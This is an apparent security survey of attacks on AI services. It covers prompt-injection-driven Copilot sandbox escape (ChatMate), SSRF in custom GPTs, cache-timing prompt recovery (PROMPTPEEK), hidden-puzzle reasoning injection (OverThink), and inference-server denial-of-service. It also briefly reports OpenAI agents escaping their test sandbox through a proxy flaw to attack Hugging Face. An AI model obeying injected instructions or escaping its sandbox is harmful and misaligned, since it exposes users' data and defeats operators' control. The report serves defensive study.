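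The attacker can repeat the last step until the conversation reaches its maximum length. With ChatMate, they could therefore ask what the victim was working on, read the answer and then request a particular email, whereas EchoLeak required an attacker to write all the instructions in advance and hope that the prompt contained something valuable.

Lahav calls this remote prompt execution, by analogy with remote code execution, and presents ChatMate as its first public example. He also credits Reprompt, an attack from the security company Varonis, as a close precursor. In Reprompt, a server based each new instruction on Copilot's last reply. Reprompt used an internet connection that Copilot was meant to have, while ChatMate had to create one.

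#### How the sandbox failed

Lahav found much the same environment that Eye Security had explored and also gained root access, this time because the root account ran a startup script that an ordinary user could edit. As in 2025, root access was of little use by itself, since the network remained closed and other users' sessions were out of reach.

It did let Lahav record the sandbox's network traffic, which showed that Copilot used Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a service anyone can rent on Microsoft's Azure cloud. So Lahav could study an identical sandbox in a private account without prompting a chatbot to run each command.

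The way out of the sandbox was a small service that accepted requests from inside it. The service was part of Azure Container Runtime, software that helps containers start quickly, and it had three flaws. It did not check who sent a request, it did not check that a name supplied by the sender stayed within the intended folder, and it copied part of the request into a settings file without checking it. By combining these flaws, Lahav could write almost any file on the host machine as root and then make the host run a program.

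For a long time, Lahav did not know that the service was writing to the host, and put the project aside for about a month. Lahav eventually discovered it was by testing which files existed where the service was writing. Some of them normally appear only on a cloud machine, not in a container.

Lahav could already contact the service before becoming root in the sandbox. Root access may therefore have mattered more for the research, by revealing which Azure product to study, than for the escape. This fits the 2025 result that what an attacker can do from inside a sandbox depends mostly on what the sandbox can reach, and much less on the attacker's rights within it.

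#### Which boundary ChatMate crossed

Joe Hladik, who leads Rubrik Zero Labs, said in an interview sponsored by Rubrik that the researchers had gained access to "the backend infrastructure in Azure", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026). They had escaped the disposable sandbox and fully controlled its host, a machine in Microsoft's cloud. But Lahav looked for other customers' containers on that machine and found only the attacked sandbox, so the host was not shared among customers.

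The host gave the attacker an internet connection, which the sandbox lacked, but the host did not hold the victim's emails and files. At first Lahav used the connection only to copy documents that users uploaded to the sandbox, and found the result underwhelming because so little of an organisation's data goes there. The attack became much more powerful when Lahav sent prompts back into Copilot, which already had permission to search the victim's account. The attacker could then search at will through whatever that one user could read, but nothing beyond it.

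The attack needed flaws in both the model and the host. Its first and last steps depended on the model, because the hidden instructions worked only if Copilot followed them. The host's flaw was conventional, and any program in a suitable position could exploit it. Copilot occasionally treated the disguised code as suspicious and did not run it, which stopped the attack. Blocking the host's internet access or requiring a password for the service would have stopped this version of the attack every time.

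Lahav recorded the published demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the flaws, so the connection to the attacker is simulated. The rest of the demonstration is real, and Lahav reports having used the host's network to copy documents out before the fix.

#### What Microsoft changed

Lahav reported both the sandbox flaw and the flaw in the host's service on 10 February 2026. Microsoft repaired the first on 19 March and the second in mid-April, and paid a $48,000 reward. It had paid Eye Security nothing for gaining root access in the sandbox, which shows that it valued an escape to the host more highly.

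Copilot customers had nothing to install, but the same runtime service was also on machines in Azure Kubernetes Service, which organisations use to run their own containers. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), published on 9 June, tells these customers to update their machines. It says an untrusted container could take over its host if the operator had let it use the host's network. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8, and Microsoft separately rates it critical, its top category. The advisory records no exploitation.

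Lahav points out that an attacker might not need to run code in such a container. If an application there had a server-side request forgery flaw, the attacker could use it to send the request to the runtime service. The weakness found by someone investigating a chatbot therefore also threatened applications with no AI in them.

### A web address that led to the cloud's credentials

ChatGPT also had a server-side request forgery flaw, which SecurityWeek reported in November 2025. It involved custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. A feature called actions lets the person building a custom GPT connect it to an outside service by supplying that service's web address.

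Suppose someone builds a travel assistant that looks up the weather. The builder enters the address of a weather service. When a traveller asks about rain in Lisbon, OpenAI's server, rather than the traveller's computer, sends a request to that address, and ChatGPT turns the reply into an answer.

Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, noticed while building a custom GPT that OpenAI did not check these addresses properly. The builder could enter an address that worked only inside OpenAI's own network, such as that of the Azure Instance Metadata Service. This is Azure's version of the cloud metadata service that Wiz and the OpenAI agents used at Hugging Face to pose as one of the company's machines.

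The metadata service accepts requests mainly based on where they come from. A request from the server looks legitimate even if an outsider chose the address it is sent to, so the service may return a credential to a custom GPT that was set up to fetch a weather forecast. Krut got as far as making OpenAI's server query the metadata service.

As at Hugging Face, the harm from a stolen credential would depend on its permissions. Krut's query therefore shows that an outsider could reach the provider's internal network, but not that they could read anyone's chats. The attacker here is the person who sets up the custom GPT and doesn't need to hide instructions from anyone, so a model that resists prompt injection would be little help.

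A similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio came closer to shared infrastructure. Copilot Studio lets customers build their own assistants, which can also send web requests. It was supposed to block requests to internal addresses, but Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* describes a way around the block that researchers found in 2024. They could reach the metadata service and request identity tokens. They also appeared to be able to read and change documents in an internal Microsoft database.

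Several customers shared this environment, so Tenable warned that one might be able to affect another, though it did not report reading any other customer's data. The researchers used an old web flaw in a feature for fetching addresses, and got further into the systems behind the assistant than either EchoLeak or ChatMate did.

### How long the repairs took

The table gives the dates for four of the Copilot flaws.

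| Flaw | Reported to Microsoft | Repaired | Details published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| Root access in the sandbox | 18 April 2025 | By 25 July 2025 | 25 July 2025 |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| ChatMate | 10 February 2026 | 19 March and mid-April 2026 | 6 August 2026 |

A vendor can fix a hosted service for all customers at once, whereas every vLLM operator has to install the new version. Attackers therefore can't study a published fix and then look for customers who haven't installed it. But until the vendor acts, customers are exposed to a flaw they usually don't know about and may be unable to avoid. Ravia believes that no setting available to a Copilot administrator would have prevented EchoLeak.

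Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. He partly blamed the novelty of the problem, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain it to them. The host flaw behind ChatMate took only about two months to fix, perhaps because a service failing to check file names is a familiar bug with an obvious remedy. But CoSnitch took about eight months, even though EchoLeak had made such attacks known well before then, so novelty can't be the whole explanation.

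No public evidence shows that a criminal used any of these Copilot flaws. Microsoft holds the server records, so outsiders have to rely on what it reports. Customers may not be able to check either. Hladik told The Information that the ChatMate attack would not have looked suspicious in Copilot's logs. Microsoft replied that customers can view Copilot's activity in Purview, its tool for auditing and data protection, but did not immediately say whether those records include what happens in the sandbox.

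## Shared inference servers: requests that disturb, expose or stall other customers

The machine that hosted Copilot's sandbox in the ChatMate attack served only one customer, which limited what an attacker could reach. An inference server, however, usually serves many customers at once because the chips that run large models are so expensive. Those customers share the server's processor time, memory and sometimes stored results. An attacker can exploit this sharing with valid requests, without needing malformed media files like those that crashed vLLM.

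### Why one customer's work affects another's

A model first processes the whole prompt and stores the intermediate results in the KV cache. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored results from memory. Reading the weights takes about as long for one request as for twenty, so the server saves a lot of time by generating tokens for many requests together, which is called batching.

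A simple server waits for every answer in a batch to finish before it starts the next batch, so one long answer delays the other requests. vLLM and SGLang use continuous batching, which lets the server change the batch after every token. When an answer finishes, a waiting request takes its place immediately.

The KV cache limits how many requests fit in a batch. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, put its size at roughly a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens would need about 10 gigabytes on a chip that might have 80 gigabytes of memory. Servers therefore reuse stored results where they can. If a firm's assistant puts the same 2,000-token system prompt before every question, the server can process those tokens once and use the results for every employee.

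The server can reuse results only for an identical beginning, because the results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. Two customers who both start with "Write a polite letter to my" can share the results for those words, but a third who starts with "Please write" can't use them. The server keeps the results after answering, until it needs the memory for something else. Unless the operator keeps each customer's results separate, another customer's request can reuse them.

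### GRIEF: an attacker who follows the rules

Ordinary tests check requests one at a time, so they miss failures that occur only when requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) describes GRIEF, which searches for these failures. GRIEF is a fuzzer, a program that sends software many varied inputs and watches for problems. Each of its inputs is a timed group of requests. For example, it might send request A, send request B five milliseconds later, and cancel A before the server has finished. It then changes the timings, adds or removes events, and combines groups that put the server under strain. GRIEF imitates an attacker who is an ordinary client of the programming interface, with no special access and no malformed data.

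GRIEF ran for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a version of the Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion weights to keep each test quick. The paper reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the servers' developers confirmed 10 and two received CVEs. Its breakdown by type accounts for only 13.

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated outputs | 5 | 2 | 7 |
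| Stalled neighbours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crashes and hangs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All 10 confirmed findings are in the table, so the two missing ones must be unconfirmed.

#### Contaminated outputs

To test one of the vLLM flaws, researchers gave a larger model, Qwen3-8B, school mathematics problems alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the flaw. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, 48 at a party and 15 from her own mother. The model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone. Alongside the trigger request, it left out the friend's 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The reply was fluent and the server reported no error, so a customer would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

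The authors attribute this to leftover data in the KV cache, but that explanation is in dispute. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) quotes a third party who thinks the differences may be normal. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so results can change slightly when a server groups requests differently and does its sums in a different order. That can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. The proposed patch did not fix the problem. Published severity scores for the flaw range from 2.9 to 6.3, according to GCVE (2026).

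The experiment offers some support to each side. A normal neighbouring request did not change the answers, which suggests that sharing a batch is not enough by itself. However, three unrelated texts used as the trigger each produced exactly the same wrong answer. If the model had been reading leftovers from the attacker's prompt, the mistake would probably have varied with the text, so the result fits the rounding explanation at least as well.

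Under either explanation, the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the victim received or read the victim's prompt. vLLM has an optional setting for operators who need answers that do not depend on neighbouring requests. The dispute concerns one CVE, and resolving it would not show what caused the other six findings of this type.

#### Stalled neighbours

One kind of valid request reportedly made other customers of a vLLM server wait 1,361 times as long for the first token of their answers. At that ratio, a normal wait of 0.2 seconds would become about four and a half minutes.

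Their detailed test had eight ordinary clients and one attacker, who never had more than one request in progress. Before the attack, the clients typically waited 12.1 milliseconds for a first token. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of their requests received even a first token, typically after 18.8 seconds, and none did after those 47 minutes. The server stayed up and reported no errors. When the attacker stopped, waiting times returned to normal.

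The multiplier is large partly because the normal wait was short. If the attack mainly adds a pause of 20 or 30 seconds, a customer used to waiting 0.2 seconds would wait about half a minute, not the four and a half minutes you would get by applying the multiplier. But the multiplier leaves out the requests that never got an answer, which were the greater harm.

The attacker's request created extra work for the engine core, the process that schedules everyone's requests, and the operating system kept interrupting that process. While the engine core was paused, no customer's answer could advance. The graphics chip was often idle during the attack, whereas a computationally heavy request usually delays others by keeping the chip busy.

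#### Delayed crashes

One crash affected SGLang while it was serving LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt one model to different customers or tasks without a full copy of the model for each. GRIEF sent a burst of requests for the plain model and two adapters, with prompts of very different lengths, while the KV cache was nearly full. The server could handle each of these conditions separately, but the combination made the scheduler's record of loaded adapters differ from what the server had actually loaded. The server shut down when it detected the mismatch.

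GRIEF found this in about two minutes, and replaying the same 53 events crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The server often kept answering other requests normally for a moment before it failed, so an operator reading the log would see successful replies just before the crash and might never trace the crash to the requests that caused it.

#### What this implies for commercial services

GRIEF tested only open-source servers running on the researchers' own machines. A large commercial service may use different software, limit how fast each customer can send requests, and spread its traffic over many servers, so that an attacker stalls only a small share of customers. GRIEF's results do not show how well these measures would work.

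The small model makes the results harder to interpret. The paper argues that a tiny model on a fast H100 chip leaves plenty of spare capacity, so the failures must come from the server software and not from overload. That is reasonable for the crash. The stall, however, might cause a smaller relative delay with a larger model, because the chip would take longer over each token while the extra scheduling work stayed the same. The paper uses a larger model to study contaminated answers, but not to measure the stall.

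### Reading another customer's prompt from the cache

A shared cache can also reveal what other people have asked. If the server has already stored the results for the beginning of a prompt, it can start answering sooner. Doudali (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this by measuring the time to the first token. Suppose someone has asked for help with a letter that begins "I am resigning because". The attacker sends the same words and gets an unusually quick reply, which suggests they were in the cache. The attacker then tries different continuations and keeps whichever gets a quick reply. *CachePrune* (2026) describes this guess-and-check cycle as the procedure common to several published attacks.

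The information leaks through a side channel (an observable effect of the computation, such as its duration), even though the server has not sent the attacker any of the victim's text. This is a conventional flaw, so a more cautious model would not prevent it.

#### How PROMPTPEEK works

Network delays can easily hide a difference of a few milliseconds. Wu and colleagues' PROMPTPEEK attack avoids this problem by observing the order in which replies arrive. It relies on a scheduling rule in SGLang that first serves the waiting request with the longest match in the cache. The rule saves computation, but it also moves a request containing a correct guess forward in the queue.

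Suppose the victim's prompt begins "Imagine you are an IT expert", and the attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are". The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests likely next words, such as "a", "an" and "the".
2. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests that end in an unlikely symbol, then one request for each suggested word, then more dummies.
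3. The server processes the first dummies and stores their results. The remaining dummies now match the cache for one token more than a wrong guess does. So does the correct guess, because the victim's prompt is in the cache.
4. The reply to the correct guess arrives between the two groups of dummies, and the replies to the wrong guesses arrive last. The attacker adds the correct word and starts again.

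The researchers tested this on their own server, which ran the Llama 2 13B model on one chip. The table shows how many prompts or private inputs they recovered completely and the average number of guesses for each. In the last two columns, the attacker already knew the template, such as an app's standard wording, and was trying to recover only what the user had filled in.

| Type of prompt | Prompts tested | Recovered in full, nothing known | Guesses | Input recovered in full, template known | Guesses |
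|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blanks | 180 | 56 | 4,843 | 170 | 3,115 |
| Role-play | 153 | 120 | 1,502 | 151 | 1,234 |
| Instruction | 1,000 | 899 | 2,183 | 997 | 948 |

The paper's headline success rates, 95% with no prior knowledge and 99% with a known template, include partial recoveries. These can still do harm. In one case, the researchers recovered only part of a budgeting prompt, but that part included the user's monthly income and regular expenses.

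An attacker who knows the template needs fewer requests because their model can guess better. With a fitness template, 60 requests were enough to reveal a user's sex, age, weight and height. Rare words are the main obstacle. The researchers needed fewer than ten guesses for over 90% of tokens, but the first part of "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses without context and 24 with it.

These counts favour the attacker, because there was a single victim and the researchers did not count the dummy requests. In a separate test with many simulated users, the attack recovered nearly whole prompts with up to about 200 users, who together sent less than one request a second. With more users, new requests pushed the victim's results out of memory before the attacker could finish. On a large service, the attacker's guesses might also go to a different chip from the one holding the victim's results. The attacker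 usually can't choose whose prompt to recover unless the prompt contains something recognisable, such as a name or a template that only a few colleagues use.

Some commercial services have shared caches between customers, though. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey on securing hosted models, cites an audit of 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024. The auditors detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache between users. Providers may have changed their practice since. The audit also did not show that anyone could recover a full prompt from these services, which is much harder than detecting a cache.

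#### Separate caches and their cost

The most direct remedy is to give each customer a separate cache, so that a stranger's guess never finds a match. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), vLLM has supported this since version 0.9 through a field called a cache salt. The server adds the salt to the label it uses to look up stored results, so only requests with the same salt can share them. A firm could use one salt for all its employees, which would keep outsiders out but still let employees probe each other's prompts.

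Giving each customer a separate cache makes the server repeat work. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that this lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a model of 13 billion weights, and by 8.3% to 38.9% with one of 70 billion. With the largest increase, a half-second wait would become about 0.7 seconds. The provider also needs more memory, because it stores the same text once for each customer.

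How much a provider loses by not sharing stored results between customers depends on how much their prompts overlap. In one collection of chatbot conversations from the same paper, 25% of the stored results were reusable between users and only 7% within one user's own requests. In a collection of prompts built from common templates, the figures were 63% and zero. Much of the benefit of caching therefore comes from sharing between customers, which also creates the risk.

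The paper proposes a compromise: the server shares ordinary text and isolates text that looks private. This keeps most of the speed, but the server has to recognise private text correctly, and an unreleased business plan may look like any other paragraph. Wu and colleagues suggest that SGLang's scheduler should move a request forward only if its match is longer by several tokens, so the attacker would have to guess several words correctly at once.

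### Inputs that make one request expensive

An attacker may just want the server to do as much work as possible. An attack that makes a service unavailable or too slow to use is called a denial of service. Attackers traditionally flood the service with traffic, but some inputs take far more work for a model to process than for an attacker to send.

Researchers demonstrated this before chatbots were common. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues on sponge examples, which are inputs designed to increase energy use and processing time. They work because two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) recounts that energy use and delay rose about 30-fold on language models whose internals the researchers could inspect, and that a single input increased a commercial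 translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

The computation needed to answer a request to today's chatbots depends heavily on how many tokens the model writes, so attackers later tried to keep it writing. *Clawdrain* (2026) traces how these attacks developed from prompts that stop a model from ending its answer to hidden text that makes it reason for longer.

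#### OverThink: a puzzle hidden in a web page

Reasoning models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user, and the provider charges for them. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with an indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides a puzzle in a web page or document and gives the model a plausible reason to solve it. The model works through the puzzle and then answers the user's question correctly, so the user notices nothing wrong, except perhaps a longer wait.

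Puzzles that make a model reason at length need not be hard for people. On average, three reasoning models used about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku but fewer than 9,000 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers think puzzles with many small, checkable steps work best because the model keeps going back to correct itself.

Tests of the attack covered nine models and several sets of questions. The largest increase was for OpenAI's o1 on a set of easy factual questions, where reasoning tokens rose from about 160 to 7,440, or 46-fold. On another set, the attack raised o1's reasoning tokens from 570 to 7,150, or 13-fold. The totals under attack were similar, so the multiplier depends mostly on how much reasoning the original questions needed.

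Later versions of the paper also test coding agents, which read files other people wrote. Putting the puzzle in the agent's instruction file increased reasoning 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7-fold in the open-source agent OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model. All three still produced programs that passed their tests.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Under attack, Anthropic's Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 used about 3,600, more than the earlier o3-mini but half as many as o1. A model that is better at refusing dangerous commands may still spend tokens solving a puzzle that looks harmless.

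The defences tested were disappointing. Three commercial and open-source detectors of malicious prompts flagged nothing. Having another model remove irrelevant text worked against puzzles closely tied to the subject of the page, but it also removed useful information and roughly halved answer accuracy. Paraphrasing the page first made a generic puzzle ineffective, but a tailored one still increased the amount of reasoning by half.

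#### When a long answer harms other customers

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find prompts that make models produce extremely long answers, even when the attacker cannot inspect the model. A program repeatedly alters a short prompt, measures the length of the reply and keeps changes that lengthen it. The method worked on commercial models from several companies. To measure the effect on other customers, the researchers attacked their own server with 16 AI chips. Five requests a minute were enough to increase delays up to 100-fold and cut the server's output to as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases the server failed completely.

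Two months later, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) reported an apparently opposite result in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. When they filled between half and three-quarters of a vLLM server's workload with requests that produced very long answers, the time other customers waited for a first token rose by less than 6%. Continuous batching protected those customers, because a long answer occupies one place in the batch while short requests can still come and go through the others.

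Memory probably explains the difference. According to Wang and colleagues, continuous batching protects customers only while there is room in the KV cache, and the *ThinkTrap* attack filled its server's memory. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that targets memory directly:

- In the "fill" stage, the attacker sends requests with long answers until the cache is almost full. The next customer's request no longer fits, and everyone behind it has to wait, even those with small requests that would fit.
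- In the "squeeze" stage, the attacker adds small requests to push the server just over its limit. The server has to suspend a customer's half-finished answer and remove its stored results, then restore or recompute them later.

The second stage takes few resources from the attacker. If a suspended conversation contains 8,000 tokens, an extra request of 100 tokens can force the server to process all 8,000 again. The attacker can also tell when memory is nearly full, because the gaps between tokens grow longer as the server has more stored data to read.

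In tests on vLLM, the attack made customers wait 75 to 742 times as long as usual for the first token, and it cost 30% to 40% less than earlier attacks. As with GRIEF, the tests ran on the researchers' own servers. On a service with thousands of chips, an attacker would have to fill the memory of many servers at once to noticeably affect more than a few customers.

### Denial of wallet

A provider that can add servers to meet demand may stay online during an attack, but it still has to pay for the extra servers. A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for work that the attacker can trigger at little cost. OverThink can have this effect because many applications pay a model provider for every token but charge their users a flat fee or nothing.

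Agents are especially exposed because they call a model many times to complete one task. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to tools that models use, gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to summarise a document, write a new document from the summary, and continue until told to stop. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) adds that an attacker can use a tool's output, by making it oversized, filling it with irrelevant text that stays in the conversation, or returning errors that make the agent keep retrying.

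Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, explain why a tool's output can be so costly. The agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the operator pays for the same output repeatedly. If the original prompt has P tokens and each tool result has T, the total input over N calls is:

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens, each tool result has 5,000, and the agent calls the model 20 times. The tool has supplied 95,000 tokens by the last call, but because each call resends the prompt and all earlier results, the operator pays for 950,000 tokens of tool output, plus 20,000 for the prompt. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the bill.

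In one scenario, an attacker controls the answers of an outside service that the agent already uses. The service returns a believable page with a lot of padding and an invitation to fetch the next page. In the worst of 243 test sessions with six families of models, the agent processed 14,293 times as many input tokens over the whole session as in its first call. The most expensive session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal session. At $3.40 a session, an attacker would need many sessions, or an agent that runs for much longer, to do serious damage.

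### What limits, quotas and scheduling can do

The simplest protection is to limit the length of each answer. This stops a model from writing forever, but it also cuts off legitimate long answers. With a reasoning model, the hidden reasoning may use up the whole limit, and the customer then pays for an empty reply. The limit also applies to each answer separately. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this, in which a tool leads an agent through a long chain of calls that each stay within the limit. Zhang and colleagues cite a 658-fold increase in output tokens from that attack.

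Quotas limit what one customer can use over a longer period. A quota that counts requests is weak against this kind of attack. Li and colleagues stalled their server with five requests a minute, half the limit of ten that they describe as typical for commercial services. Counting tokens would be fairer, since a very long answer would use more of a customer's quota than a short one. To stop Fill and Squeeze, a provider might also have to limit how much of the cache one customer can occupy at once. An attacker with many accounts can get around any per-account limit.

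Zhang and colleagues propose that agent applications run four checks before sending a tool's output back to the model. The checks limit the size of the prompt, how fast it grows, how many further calls it can trigger, and the total cost. In replays, they stopped all 41 recorded attacks. In a small live test, they blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 normal tasks finish, though those tasks had only four steps each, and a longer legitimate task might look more like an attack.

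Another possible defence is to shorten the conversation. In tests, deleting old tool results made the agent fail 10 of the 12 tasks that depended on them, while compressing the results let it complete 10 or 11, depending on the provider. Few developers take such precautions. In a sample of 95 public code repositories for connecting tools to models, only 17 had any of the four types of limit, and only one limited cost.

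A spending cap limits the operator's losses, but an attacker can exploit it to interrupt the service. Once the attack uses up the budget, the agent stops and leaves the user's task unfinished. If all users share one budget, one attacker may stop the service for everyone, so the operator needs a cap for each user as well as one for the whole service.

Better scheduling can protect neighbours without restricting how much anyone uses. Continuous batching already does this when memory is plentiful. When memory is short, a server could let small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit, which would relieve the queue in the "fill" stage. The large request might then wait a very long time, so the scheduler would also have to give it a turn eventually. Better scheduling would not have helped the stalled customers in the GRIEF test, because the operating system kept interrupting the process that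 runs the scheduler. The operator would have to reject the requests that cause this before they reach that process, or run customers who must not affect each other on separate servers and pay for the unused capacity.

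## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares seven of the main cases. "Model needed" means that the attack fails unless a language model does what the attacker wants.

| Case | Input | What failed | Model needed? | Access needed | What the attacker could reach | Attack or demonstration | Repair or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathGPT, 2023 | Typed question | Code that ran the model's program | Yes | Public website | Secret key; the server's availability | Researcher's test on the live site | Replaced the key, filtered some prompts |
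| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Copilot's prompt and link filters | Yes | Victim's email address | Data the victim could read | Demonstration | Changed Copilot on Microsoft's servers |
| vLLM video link, 2026 | Crafted video | Video decoder and error messages | No | Connection to the server, even without a key | Commands on the server | Demonstration | Corrected both flaws in one release |
| Flowise, 2026 | Question about a table | List of forbidden code | Yes, for an attacker without an account | Ability to send a question | Commands on the server | Demonstration | Released two patches, the first incomplete |
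| Hugging Face, 2026 | Crafted datasets | Dataset loader | No | Ability to upload a dataset | Credentials, internal clusters, five customer datasets | Attack | Closed both routes, replaced credentials |
| ChatMate, 2026 | Word document | Copilot, then a service on the sandbox's host | Yes, for part of the attack | Victim uploads the document | Host machine and the victim's Copilot session | Demonstration | Fixed the sandbox and the host service |
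| Overlapping requests (GRIEF), 2026 | Valid requests | Inference server's handling of shared resources | No | Ordinary client | Other customers' answers and waiting times | Demonstration | Confirmed 10 of 15 findings |

In most of these attacks, data from an untrusted person directs what a component does, and that component has more authority than its task requires. MathGPT's server ran text as a program, and Copilot followed instructions in an email as if the user had written them. A video file also directs its decoder, by specifying which data goes in which buffer.

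The harm depends largely on the component's authority. A program that did sums could get the key to a GPT-3 account, and one that converted datasets could get administrator rights over several clusters. Neither needed this access for its task, but it was available because of where the programs ran and which credentials were within reach. Eye Security's researchers, by contrast, had full control of Copilot's sandbox and gained nothing from it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, therefore argues for assessing the model together with the software around it. A model with a hidden malicious rule may be harmless if it has no authority, and too much authority can let an ordinary model do great damage even if it is only somewhat easy to mislead.

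Hugging Face's repairs covered access permissions as well as the loader. Forkast reports that the connector whose credential had opened several clusters now has a separate credential for each one. A stolen credential would therefore open only one cluster.

The same pattern appears in sandbox escapes. OpenAI's agents had to get out of their test environment before they could attack Hugging Face. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy for software packages, one of the main connections that OpenAI allowed between the sandbox and the internet. The proxy accepted requests from the agents and had network access that they lacked. ChatMate escaped through a service on the host for much the same reason. A sandbox usually needs a few such services to be useful, and each is a possible way out.

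EchoLeak fits the pattern less well. Answering a question about parental leave requires only the firm's leave policy, but the next question may require different documents, which can't be predicted, and customers pay for Copilot to search everything they can read. Reducing its authority would therefore remove part of the product, whereas the dataset worker's route to administrator rights could be closed without losing anything useful.

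The attacks on shared servers hardly fit at all. Zhao and colleagues sent valid requests, and the failures appeared only when those requests overlapped with others. Narrower permissions would not have helped the waiting customers, because the server has to handle everyone's requests.

### The 41 flaws in LiLCVE

These cases became known because they were striking, so they can't show how often an attack depends on the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* tries to measure this. The researchers took 230 open-source projects listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people to report flaws in AI software. They searched three public databases for flaws in those projects and collected 2,888 records after removing duplicates. Five security researchers then examined each flaw to decide whether an attack had to involve a language model.

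They classed 2,772 of the flaws as unrelated to language models. The remaining 116 make up a dataset called LiLCVE. Of these, 41 were model-mediated and 75 were other flaws in systems that use language models. The table divides the 41 by what the software did with the model's output.

| What the software did | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the output as code or evaluated it as an expression | 20 | LangChain's mathematics component |
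| Ran it as a database query | 7 | LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data |
| Let it choose a tool or the tool's inputs | 7 | mcp-markdownify-server, a tool server for AI assistants |
| Displayed it unsafely, for example as part of a web page | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface |
| Parsed it or passed it to other code | 3 | vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser |

The underlying programming errors are old. Four standard types of injection account for 65.9% of the model-mediated flaws. The other 75 flaws look more like those in any web software, such as file paths that lead outside the intended folder.

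Of the 41 model-mediated flaws, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical. The paper's abstract puts this share 15.5 percentage points above that for other flaws in LLM systems and 30.3 points above that for conventional software, but the main text gives 28.8 and 35.1. In both versions, model-mediated flaws are more often rated critical, but the size of the gap is unreliable.

Some of the severity comes from the mix of flaws. Nearly half of the 41 involve running the model's output as code, and code execution tends to score highly however the attacker achieves it. The vLLM video flaw, for example, scored 9.8 even though the attack does not rely on a model. This study does not compare model-mediated code execution with conventional code execution, so it cannot show whether a model's involvement makes a flaw worse.

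Scorers also disagree about how to account for the model. An attacker can't be certain that a model will comply, and the scoring system's attack complexity rating could reflect this. An outsider could exploit the two Flowise flaws only through the model, but GitLab rates the complexity as low in its April entry and high in its August entry. Such choices can move a flaw between high and critical severity, and in a sample of 41, each flaw that moves changes the critical share by about 2.4 percentage points.

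### How well AI repaired them

LiLCVE also tested whether AI could repair the flaws, using all 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A repair counted only if it stopped every tested variant of the attack and the software's normal functions still worked.

On average, the combinations fixed 25.8% of the model-mediated flaws, a rate 10.8 percentage points lower than for the other flaws in LLM systems. The paper also reports a 15.5-point gap with conventional software, but that comparison is much weaker because it relies on seven published benchmark scores, six of which are for fixing ordinary bugs rather than security flaws.

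The averages don't show how much repair rates varied between categories of flaw. The best combination, the repair tool OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41 model-mediated flaws (54%) and 42 of the 75 others (56%). Among the model-mediated flaws, it repaired 15 of the 20 in which software ran the model's output as code, probably because the dangerous line is easy to find, but only 5 of the 18 that involved database queries, tool choices or displayed output. Fifteen of the 20 combinations fixed none of the display flaws they attempted.

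Other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Before any adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 42% lower for model-mediated flaws. After the researchers adjusted for all the other factors they considered, such as programming language and severity, the odds were 22% lower, but the paper gives no margin of error for that figure. Stronger models have come out since, so current success rates may well be higher.

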